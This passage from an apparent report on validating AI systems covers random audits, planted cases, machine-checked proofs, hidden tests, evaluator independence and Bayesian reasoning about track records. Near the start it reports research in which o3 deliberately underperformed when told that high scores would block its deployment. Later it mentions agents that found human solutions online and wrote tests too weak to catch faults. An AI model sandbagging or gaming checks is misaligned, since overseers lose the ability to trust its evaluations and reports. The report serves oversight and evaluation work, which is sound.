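The OpenAI researchers made a similar comparison with versions of o3 from different points in its training. In one version of a test, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, they told it that scoring below the threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly. Deliberate underperformance in that version rose from 1.7% of runs after this stage of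 training to 10.8% in the released model.

A validator can use the same design wherever she suspects that a model's effort depends on what the work is for. She needs enough items, since the 10-point gap in the example has a margin of error of about 12 points with 100 items in each version and about 4 points with 1,000. The margins are wider if several items belong to the same task. The design detects only a difference in performance between the two descriptions, so a model that underperforms equally under both will show no gap.

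## Sources of evidence that the AI does not control

A validator who suspects that a model recognises its tests, or that its graders share its mistakes, needs evidence the model can't influence. The six designs below can supply it, though each removes only some kinds of influence.

| Design | Influence it removes | Cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | The AI decides which cases people check | Reviewers' time, mostly spent on cases with nothing wrong | Very rare failures, and errors that reviewers can't see |
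| Randomised withholding | The AI changes the outcome or hides it | Some people go without useful help, or get a worse decision | Effects that spread from one person to another |
| Delayed outcomes | The AI sways the checker or supplies the grader | Months or years of waiting | Outcomes the AI changed, and failures that never surface |
| Planted cases | The AI decides which cases people check, or supplies the grader | Building realistic cases and removing them afterwards | Failures nobody thought to plant |
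| Mechanical proof | The AI sways the checker, supplies the grader or recognises the test | Stating exactly what the software must do | Anything the statement leaves out |
| Outside records | The AI sways the checker or supplies the grader | Getting the records and finding a fair comparison | Harm that nobody records, and outcomes the AI changed |

Randomised withholding means hiding the AI's answer in a random share of cases, and delayed outcomes include the cancers that doctors find between screenings.

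A random audit is usually the best place to start if failures are common enough to turn up in a few hundred cases. Planted cases suit rarer failures. Proof works only for properties that somebody can state exactly, and outside records help only when mistakes leave a trace with the police, an insurer or the public.

### Planted cases

Airports have long used planted cases to test the people who screen luggage. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, which makes it impossible to measure detection from real bags. Software called threat image projection occasionally inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the software shows that the picture was fake, and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, the software records a miss and alerts them.

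The detection rate is

detection rate = planted threats reported / all planted threats shown

A screener who reports 40 of 50 planted threats has a detection rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Someone who reported every bag would score 100%, so the airport also needs to know what share of ordinary bags the screener reports. Real threats among those bags are too rare to change that share much.

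An insurer can test its fraud detector in the same way by planting 200 invented fraudulent claims. Suppose the detector catches 90% of crude fraud and 45% of subtle fraud, and real fraudulent claims are 60% crude and 40% subtle. Its true sensitivity is then 72%. If 160 of the planted claims are crude and 40 are subtle, the detector catches 144 + 18 = 162, or 81%. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the estimated range excludes the true figure. The insurer could correct the estimate by measuring the two catch rates separately and weighting them by the real mix of fraud, but it would need a random audit to learn that mix.

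Past frauds are the easiest source of planted claims for testing the detector, but they are the worst if the detector found them, because it will mostly catch copies of them again. The insurer should include frauds discovered through tip-offs and have investigators invent new schemes.

Planted cases must also stay unrecognised. Screeners who see the same few pictures for years may memorise them, and an invented customer with a newly opened account may look odd to a detector for reasons unrelated to fraud. To check for this, the insurer can train a simple classifier to separate planted bad claims from real bad ones. If the classifier's AUC is well above 0.5, the detector could be using the same clues. The insurer should keep the list of planted claims where the AI can't read it, and staff must remove the claims before anyone pays them or trains on them.

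Planting many cases can change how people search. In a laboratory task resembling luggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Human reviewers may likewise become more alert when many claims are fake, so an insurer testing them should plant only a few. This doesn't apply to a fraud model with fixed settings, which gives a claim the same score however many others are fake.

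### Proofs that a machine checks

In formal verification, somebody writes an exact statement about a program, and a person or an AI writes a proof of that statement in a language that a computer can check. The checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the stated assumptions or from earlier steps. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so experts can examine it thoroughly once and then use it on proofs from any source, including sources they don't trust.

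A proof checker lets people rely on proofs that nobody could read. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' length as 180 million lines, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) gives it as a billion. The disagreement doesn't affect the proofs' validity, since the checker has to go through every line either way.

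The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Each test can try only some of the possible inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned 239 existing tests into statements about every input under 64 megabytes. For each one, Claude proved that the program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The kernel, or small core, of the widely used proof checker Rocq then checked the proofs.

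Each proof applies to one compiled program, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. It doesn't cover other kinds of processor, or parts of the library that the test never calls. A library that returned the wrong answer could also pass, unless one of its internal checks caught the mistake.

Claude patched some programs before proving them safe, so a user needs the patched version for the proof to apply. Anthropic could not prove some other targets and is publishing their specifications. A validator should ask how many of these there were, because the figure of 123 includes only successes.

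Somebody still has to confirm that the statement being proved is the one people want. If the clothes and laptop shop asks for a proof that its refund program never pays back more than the customer spent, a program that never refunds anything would satisfy that requirement.

In mathematics, the statement being proved is often short. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), but the theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians can check that line and the definitions behind it. A statement about software may depend on long descriptions of the processor, the operating system and the program's purpose, and a mistake in any of them can make a valid proof useless.

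When the company Succinct had Claude verify the mathematics of a system called VEIL, a mistake in the part that everyone had to trust made one theorem weaker than the claim in the company's paper. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, but Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that staff found most such problems only after building a tool for auditing the statements. In another case, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind had announced the verification of core parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Gunton later described previously unknown gaps in that verification.

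Marketing can make it harder to see the gap between what a proof states and what it is meant to establish. In *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Symbolic Software describes submitting four fixes in two days to libcrux, a cryptographic library advertised as formally verified. Bhargavan argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that developers should state what they have verified, against which specification, and what they assume.

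If the AI writes both the statement to be proved and the proof, it again sets the standard its work is judged by, however strict the proof checker is. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude write a formal model of some of the company's code, which led to 16 bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run does not yet establish that the code is correct. Their firm sells verification services, though their argument doesn't depend on that.

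A validator can check a statement without reading the proof:

1. Have someone who knows what the software is for write down its requirements before seeing the AI's version.
2. Compare the two, including every definition and assumption that the formal statement relies on.
3. Think of several programs that are plainly wrong, such as the one that never pays refunds, and see whether the statement rules them out.
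4. Run the checker again on a separate machine, on the exact version that people will use.

### Code that passes its tests

Most software has tests but no proof of correctness, and a test covers only the cases its writer chose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has twice measured how far code that passes its tests falls short of what a project would accept.

For the larger comparison, METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade solutions to real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much their decisions vary, so METR divided each model's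 acceptance rate by 0.68.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the patches' test pass rate. Roughly half of the patches that passed were not good enough to merge. Some had bugs or broke other code, but others were just badly written, so the gap includes more than wrong answers.

The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. The maintainers also knew that the patches had passed automatic tests, which may have made them more generous. Current agents may do better than those in the study, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agents could not respond to feedback as a human developer would.

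Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may reject other correct solutions. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one.

The earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), is closer to the case of an agent that writes its own tests. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks and had to supply tests with their code. METR then ran tests written by the original human authors, which the agents never saw, and 38% of attempts passed. METR staff reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none that a project could merge unchanged.

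For 14 of the 15 patches, including all four that had passed the hidden tests, the agent's own tests left major parts of the task uncovered. The sample is small and the model is old, but a company that saw only the agents' tests would have had little basis for telling good patches from bad.

The hidden tests worked because the agents could not see or edit them. Even so, some agents found the original human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. If a company has no hidden tests, an engineer can break the finished code in ten different ways and run the agent's tests on each version. If the tests still pass on four versions, they miss 40% of these faults. The engineer should choose the faults, since an agent might pick ones that its tests already catch.

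### Forecasting contests and crash records

Forecasts of public events can be checked against answers that no forecaster supplies. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, people and AI systems give probabilities for questions such as whether a law will pass by a certain date. Metaculus, rather than the outside developer who enters a bot, settles each question under rules it publishes in advance and calculates the scores.

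AFP (2026) reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. But luck partly determines who wins a contest with many entrants. In a separate comparison, Metaculus pooled forecasters into teams on questions from May to August. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

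Forecasting contests can still give a misleading picture of a bot's reliability. A bot that can see other people's forecasts may copy them, so its record partly reflects their skill. If an organiser picks the "best" bots by their scores on the same questions used for the comparison, the result favours the bots. Contests also cover only questions that resolve soon and clearly, so good results may not carry over to forecasts about the distant future.

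When a driverless car is in a crash that injures someone, another driver, the police, a hospital or an insurer usually has evidence of it, but the car's company may still do the analysis. Waymo, for example, compared its own cars' crashes with those of human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

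Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires an estimate of how often people would crash on the same roads. For every 100 injury crashes expected of people, Waymo's cars had 18, a reduction of 82%. If the estimate is twice too high, people would have had 50 crashes, and the reduction is 64%. The estimate would have to be more than five and a half times too high for the advantage to disappear. The exact figure is therefore somewhat uncertain, but an error in the estimate is unlikely to reverse the conclusion. Outside researchers could resolve more of the uncertainty if they had the number of crashes and miles for each type of road.

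Injury records also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include these incidents.

### Who runs the check

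Waymo's analysis raises a problem that better data won't solve, because the developer has an interest in the result and may control what an outside evaluator can see or publish. After leading AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) discussed how to make the results useful.

Access often comes with limits on publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Readers can see which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, but they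 have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

Companies may also give less access than they promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the access that employees have.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations including METR, set out its demands in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. It wants evaluators to see what senior staff doing similar work can see, and to publish their findings after a limited redaction process. It also wants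 them to be protected from retaliation and to keep their funding if their findings are unwelcome.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, full of loopholes. Its employment check covers only whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. He reports that one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

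Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Another worry is that an evaluator may soften its findings to be invited back.

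These criticisms show what the standard would permit, but they do not establish that any evaluator changed a finding. The Forum calls AEF-1 one example of the conditions it wants and says far more work is necessary. Its letter addresses the fear of losing work by asking for secure funding and protection from retaliation, but the letter can't make companies provide either.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many Forum members depend on money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement with its own views on AI risk, and that staff move between these groups and the industry. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field, and proposes a common fund that the AI companies would pay into. Such a fund would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator, but all the companies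 might still prefer lenient evaluators.

A validator who relies on an outside evaluation should ask who paid for it, whether the evaluator could have published a bad result, and which of the evaluator's staff had worked for the developer or a competitor in the past four years or were seeking a job at either. The validator should also ask who chose the material, because if the developer's own model selected the transcripts that the evaluators read, the AI still determined which cases were checked.

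## How much trust a track record earns

A validator usually ends up with a mixed record, in which the AI shaped some of the results and could not have affected others. One rule covers all of it. A result is evidence of reliability to the extent that a reliable AI would have been more likely to produce it than an unreliable one:

odds after = odds before × P(result if reliable) / P(result if unreliable)

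Suppose a validator starts at even odds that an AI is reliable, and the AI has a clean record that its own outputs helped produce. A reliable AI would get such a record 95% of the time and an unreliable one 90% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so her belief that the AI is reliable rises from 50% to 51%.

If she instead draws 60 cases at random and experts answer them blind, a perfect score is much stronger evidence that the AI is reliable. Suppose a reliable AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases and an unreliable one in 5%. The reliable AI would get all 60 right with probability 0.999^60, or 94%, and the unreliable one with probability 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The ratio is about 20, so a perfect score raises her belief that the AI is reliable to 95%.

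That figure depends on where she starts and what she means by "unreliable":

| Belief before | Error rate of an unreliable AI | Errors in 60 audits | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0 | 95% |
| 50% | 1% | 0 | 63% |
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 69% |
| 50% | 5% | 1 | 28% |

An AI that is wrong 1% of the time would pass 60 audits in a row more often than not, so passing them does little to rule out a 1% error rate.

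She can also work out in advance how much a clean result could tell her:

belief after ≤ belief before / chance of a clean result

The self-confirming record had a 92.5% chance of being clean, averaged over reliable and unreliable AIs, so it could not have raised her belief above 54%. If a company's staff are almost certain before a test that the AI will pass, a pass is very weak evidence that it is reliable. Extending the record hardly helps, because a process that hid one month's errors will probably hide the next month's too, so the second clean month has a ratio even closer to 1.

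### A driver who checks her fuel gauge by reading it

Philosophers have long argued about self-confirming records. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then notes that the reading matched the tank. After many days she has a long run of matches and concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank with a dipstick. An insurer does the same thing if it files every unflagged claim as good and then counts how often the AI agreed with the file.

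This reasoning is called bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is reliable, reliabilism implies that Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and the conclusion she draws from them are all justified. Vogel thought a theory with this result must be wrong.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is wider and affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses one of Cohen's examples, in which his son worries that a red-looking table in a shop may be a white table under red light. Cohen imagines answering that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red light. This knowledge comes too easily, since nobody has looked at the lamps. A bank would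 reason the same way if it argued that the AI passed a payment as genuine, so the payment is genuine, so the AI made no mistake.

The natural remedy, demanding proof of reliability before trusting any source, would require Roxanne to check the dipstick before using it to check the gauge, and to check whatever she used for that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that she would eventually have to rely on a source she had already used. James Van Cleve argues that theories that make this demand lead to scepticism about nearly everything.

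William Alston accepted that some circularity is unavoidable, because nobody can confirm that the senses are generally accurate without using them. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he argued that a circular track record can still justify trust in a source that is in fact reliable, but cannot rationally persuade somebody who doubts it. He later noted that a crystal ball's own record can establish its reliability in the same way, if the ball is reliable, so this defence doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones.

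A validator's job is to tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one. She has less excuse for circularity than Alston's perceivers do, because people can usually compare an AI with something else. She needs a source whose mistakes would not match the AI's, but she doesn't need to prove to a sceptic that this source is reliable.

### Inquiries that cannot return a bad result

Titelbaum locates the fault in what he calls a no-lose investigation. Someone investigates a claim, and three things are true:

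1. She has no justification for the claim beforehand.
2. She knows beforehand that the investigation will not give her justification for rejecting it.
3. She knows beforehand that, if the claim is true, the investigation will give her justification for believing it.

He holds that no correct theory of justification allows this, except in odd cases such as those involving memory loss. His example is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. The jester happens to be a seducer, and every story he tells is true. The king has still learned nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard similar stories either way.

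Vogel had anticipated this diagnosis and was unconvinced, because the process by which a person knows that she is conscious can only give one answer, yet is reliable. Titelbaum replies that this case does not meet the first condition, since she can never investigate the question without already having justification for the answer. An AI's reliability is different because a validator starts without knowing it.

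So before anyone compiles a record, the validator can ask for a list of the results that would count against the AI. In the claims file from the start of this report, missed frauds would not have shown up as evidence against the AI's sensitivity, however many there were. Most real records are less extreme. The self-confirming record had a 95% chance of being clean if the AI was reliable and a 90% chance if it wasn't, so it could have come out badly, which would have lowered the validator's belief that the AI was reliable from 50% to 33%. The record would pass Titelbaum's test, but the likelihood ratio shows that it is nearly worthless.

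One principle that Titelbaum says would rule out no-lose investigations is that people can always tell when they lack justification for a claim. Ending an investigation without justification would then be evidence that the claim was false. Validators can sometimes reason the same way. If a reliable AI would probably have passed an outside audit by June, and the vendor has no pass to show in July, validators should lower the odds that the AI is reliable.

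### The reliabilist defence

Despite the example, *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) still counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification. Its defenders can point out that rival theories face the same problem, and that avoiding it seems to lead to scepticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, they may also be able to forbid no-lose investigations without giving up the rest of the theory. But *A Reductio for Reliabilism* (Weatherson 2009) argues that one such repair, by Hilary Kornblith, makes the problem harder to solve.

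The defence offers validators a useful caution, because Roxanne's gauge is reliable however poor her reasons for thinking so. An AI with a self-confirming record may also be excellent. Discovering that the record is worthless therefore gives a validator reason to gather better evidence, but not to think the AI is bad. Her confidence in the AI should return to what it was before she saw the record.

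Jonathan Weisberg explains more fully where the reasoning fails. He compares bootstrapping to generalising from a small or biased sample, according to the abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'bootstrapping'*, and argues that reliabilists can accept this explanation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his idea of epistemic feedback, in which a person infers some intermediate conclusions from her premises, then infers a final conclusion from those. Feedback occurs if the final conclusion is more probable given the intermediate conclusions than given the premises.

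Roxanne's premises are the gauge's readings, which by themselves are not evidence of its accuracy. From them she draws intermediate conclusions about how much fuel was in the tank. When she treats these conclusions as facts and compares them with the readings, the gauge looks accurate. A validator can apply this to an AI's record by deleting every label that somebody inferred from the AI's output and recalculating the odds from the rest. If 940 of 1,000 labels are copies of the AI's answers and 60 come from blind audits, the validator has 60 results.

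Igor Douven and Christoph Kelp reply that Weisberg's ban is too sweeping and that modest restrictions would be enough. This has some practical support, because a source's own outputs can occasionally show that it is unreliable. If Roxanne's gauge jumped from a quarter to full overnight with nobody near the car, she would have good reason to distrust it without a dipstick. Alvin Goldman has similarly argued that if eyesight went wrong at random, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs. But a gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high gives consistent readings. Checking an AI against itself can therefore uncover erratic mistakes, as contradiction checks on AI graders do, but not systematic ones.

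### What a clean sample rules out

If an AI's error rate is r, the chance that n independent random cases contain no errors is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Sixty clean audits are thus consistent with error rates up to about 5%, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n. If the audit finds one error, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n, so for 60 audits it rises to about 8%.

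The 95% describes the method, not the validator's belief that the AI is reliable. If she had initially given the AI only a 10% chance of being reliable, the same 60 audits would have raised that to 69%.

Another calculation is often closer to what a company needs to know. Somebody who starts out treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then sees n clean cases, should give the next m cases this chance of being clean:

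(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 60 clean cases, there is about a 50% chance that the next 60 are also clean, and a 9% chance that the next 600 are. Without other evidence, a clean record is therefore a poor basis for expecting a much longer clean run.

### Correlated, unnoticed and unchecked cases

The 3/n rule assumes that each case gives the AI a separate chance to fail. If the results have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, n results are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones, by the same formula as for panels of AI graders. A thousand cases are worth about 91 independent ones if the correlation is 0.01, and about 10 if it is 0.1.

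Suppose the clothes and laptop shop's AI gets every reply wrong in one week out of 20, whenever there is a sale with special terms, and every reply right in the other weeks. Its error rate is 5%. Sixty audits from 60 different weeks would find no errors only 4.6% of the time, but 60 audits from a single week would find no errors 95% of the time, because they amount to one observation.

A clean record contains no failures, so the validator can't use it to estimate ρ, the correlation between failures. She has to estimate ρ from other data, such as the mistakes of earlier versions, or spread the audit over as many weeks, customers and products as she can.

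Failures that nobody notices weaken a record in a similar way. If people detect and report only a share d of failures, then n cases without a reported failure limit the error rate to

r ≈ 3 / (d × n)

Suppose the shop has sent 30,000 replies without a complaint. If every customer who received a wrong answer complained, the error rate would be at most 0.01%. If only one in 100 of them did, it could be as high as 1%. If the shop doesn't know d, the share who complain, the 30,000 replies put no upper limit on the error rate. Planted cases can measure d for reviewers but not for customers, who don't know they are checking anything.

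Unchecked cases should enter the calculation as a range, because counting them as correct would hide how much the result depends on why they were skipped. Suppose reviewers draw 60 cases, find 54 correct and skip 6. The error rate in the sample is then between 0% and 10%. If the reviewers skipped the six because of a public holiday, the 54 correct cases still raise a validator's confidence in the AI from 50% to 94%. If they skipped them because the answers looked hard to judge, all six could be wrong, and an AI with an error rate of 0.1% would not plausibly make that many errors.

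### The limits of testing

Safety engineers have dealt with clean records for decades, in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

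By the 3/n rule, confirming the requirement through testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 340 years, if the copies faced independently chosen conditions. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no existing method could validate such reliability in systems that depend on complex software, even when engineers combined different kinds of evidence.

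Finding and fixing faults gets slower too. Their data from a command and control system show how long testers had to run it to reach a given average time between failures.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure | Running time divided by that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 71 |

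This is probably because faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so engineers remove them first. That leaves many faults that each cause trouble very rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad it might be. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long period of use without it causing a failure. They add that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

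### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes guidance on inferring the reliability of existing software from its operating history. Engineers call software with a sufficient history "proven in use". In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls that a US company and its partner wanted to use their software in new nuclear reactors, arguing that it had run for four or five decades without failing. Loebl was in a group working for the US nuclear regulator, which asked him to find reasons to accept or reject this argument.

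Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out what they think such an argument requires. The standard's guidance uses the mathematics behind the 3/n rule, so 30,000 uses without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. They consider the guidance sparse and sometimes misleading, because developers are tempted to "put in the numbers" without checking three conditions:

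- Each run must be a fresh start, unaffected by earlier runs.
- People must detect every failure and raise no false alarms.
- Future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, which means identical and not merely similar.

They illustrate the last condition with software that stops doing its normal job when a certain combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records don't cover this mode because ordinary users never enter it. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new customer's plant, the software will fail there despite its flawless history. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

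An AI can easily violate all three conditions. An agent that keeps notes between tasks does not start each task afresh. Customers don't report wrong answers that they believe. People who use a chatbot keep changing what they ask, partly because of its earlier answers. Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that anyone could show the inputs to be identical even for an ordinary operating system with 100 million failure-free hours. The 3/n limit from operating history is therefore a best case for most AI products. Random blind audits need fewer of these assumptions because reviewers look for failures instead of waiting for reports. Their results still apply only while the inputs stay much the same.

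### Conservative Bayesian inference

A validator who uses odds needs a starting belief, and two people with different starting beliefs can reach different conclusions from the same audit. In conservative Bayesian inference, the validator states only the beliefs she can defend, then calculates the least favourable result consistent with them.

Suppose she commits only to a 50% chance that the AI's error rate is at most 0.1%, with no view about how the other 50% is spread over higher rates. Her confidence in any claim is lowest if that other 50% all sits just above the claimed limit, because those are the excess rates that a clean audit does least to rule out. The table gives her lowest possible confidence in each claim.

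| Claim about the error rate | After 60 clean audits | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| At most 1% | 63% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| At most 0.2% | 51% | 57% | 95% |
| At most 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 95% for 60 audits matches the figure in the first example, which is a cautious answer to a modest question. The last row never improves because an AI with an error rate slightly above 0.1% would produce almost the same audit results as one at exactly 0.1%. To improve on this, she would have to defend a more detailed starting belief, such as a 20% chance that the rate is below 0.01%.

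Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case chance that software will run without failure in future. With the belief above and 60 clean audits, the chance that the next answer is wrong is at most about 0.56%.

These calculations still treat the audits as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) instead includes the assessor's doubts about independence. In its example of a nuclear plant's protection system, assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests, as the shop's AI would in any week without a sale.

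### Setting the stakes

A company can usually choose how much an AI may do without a person's approval, rather than having to trust it completely or not at all. It can base that choice on the independent part of the record. Suppose the shop wants its AI to grant refunds on its own. So far the AI has granted 10,000 with a manager's approval, and no customer has complained.

1. *Fix the budget first.* The shop expects 2,000 refunds before its next review and will accept $1,000 in wrongly paid ones.
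2. *Separate out the independent evidence.* The 10,000 approvals don't count, because the managers saw the AI's decision first and nobody complains about a refund they weren't owed. The shop also has 600 blind audits of randomly drawn decisions, ten a week for 60 weeks, with no errors.
3. *Keep any errors from the rest.* An error that surfaced in spite of a process that tends to hide errors is strong evidence against the AI.
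4. *Allow for correlation.* Judging from earlier versions' mistakes, the correlation within a week is about 0.11. Each week's ten audits are then worth about five, which makes 300.
5. *Allow for missed errors.* Reviewers caught 80% of planted wrong refunds, so the 300 are worth 240.
6. *Calculate the limit.* The error rate could be as high as 3/240, or 1.25%, which would mean 25 wrong refunds. Dividing $1,000 by 25 gives $40.

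The AI may therefore grant refunds of up to $40 on its own, and a person approves larger ones. If the shop had counted all 10,000 approvals as successes, the upper limit on the error rate would have been 0.03%, and the AI could have granted refunds of up to about $1,670. The corrections for correlation and missed errors are approximate, so the shop should round the refund limit down.

This method works for losses that add up. If a single mistake could kill someone or ruin the company, the acceptable error rate may be one in a million or less, and confirming that would take three million clean, independent audits. No track record of ordinary length can justify trusting the AI with such stakes, so the company would need another protection, such as a hard limit outside the AI's control, a delay during which people can reverse the decision, or a proof about the part of the system that matters.

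The shop should lower the limit whenever the evidence no longer describes the system in use, and raise it again as new audits come in.

| Change | What still counts | What the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Old audits on which both models make the same decision | Blind checks of the other old cases, and new random audits |
| New task or new customers | Old audits, for the old task only | Random audits of the new cases |
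| New reviewers, instructions or AI grader | Audits completed before the change | A new measurement of how many errors the process catches |

The old audited cases are useful for comparing models only if nobody used them to train or choose the new one. New random audits are necessary either way, because the new model can match the old model's decisions on 600 audited cases and still have a new fault elsewhere.

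How far to lower the limit depends on how likely the change was to matter. Suppose the validator was 95% confident in the old model and believes there is an 80% chance that an update left its reliability unchanged. If the update did change it, her confidence returns to 50%. Her overall confidence in the new model is therefore 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. With the error rates of 0.1% and 5% from the first example, she needs about 23 clean audits to get back to 95%, compared with 59 if she had started again from 50%. She should start again unless she has a reason for the 80%, such as audits before and after many earlier updates.

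The company that wants to expand the AI's role should not decide whether a change matters. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, proposes an independent annual audit of how a company records failures. It also proposes that the company report every failure, software change and unforeseen change in the operating environment to an independent assessor, who would decide whether the case for the software's safety still holds.

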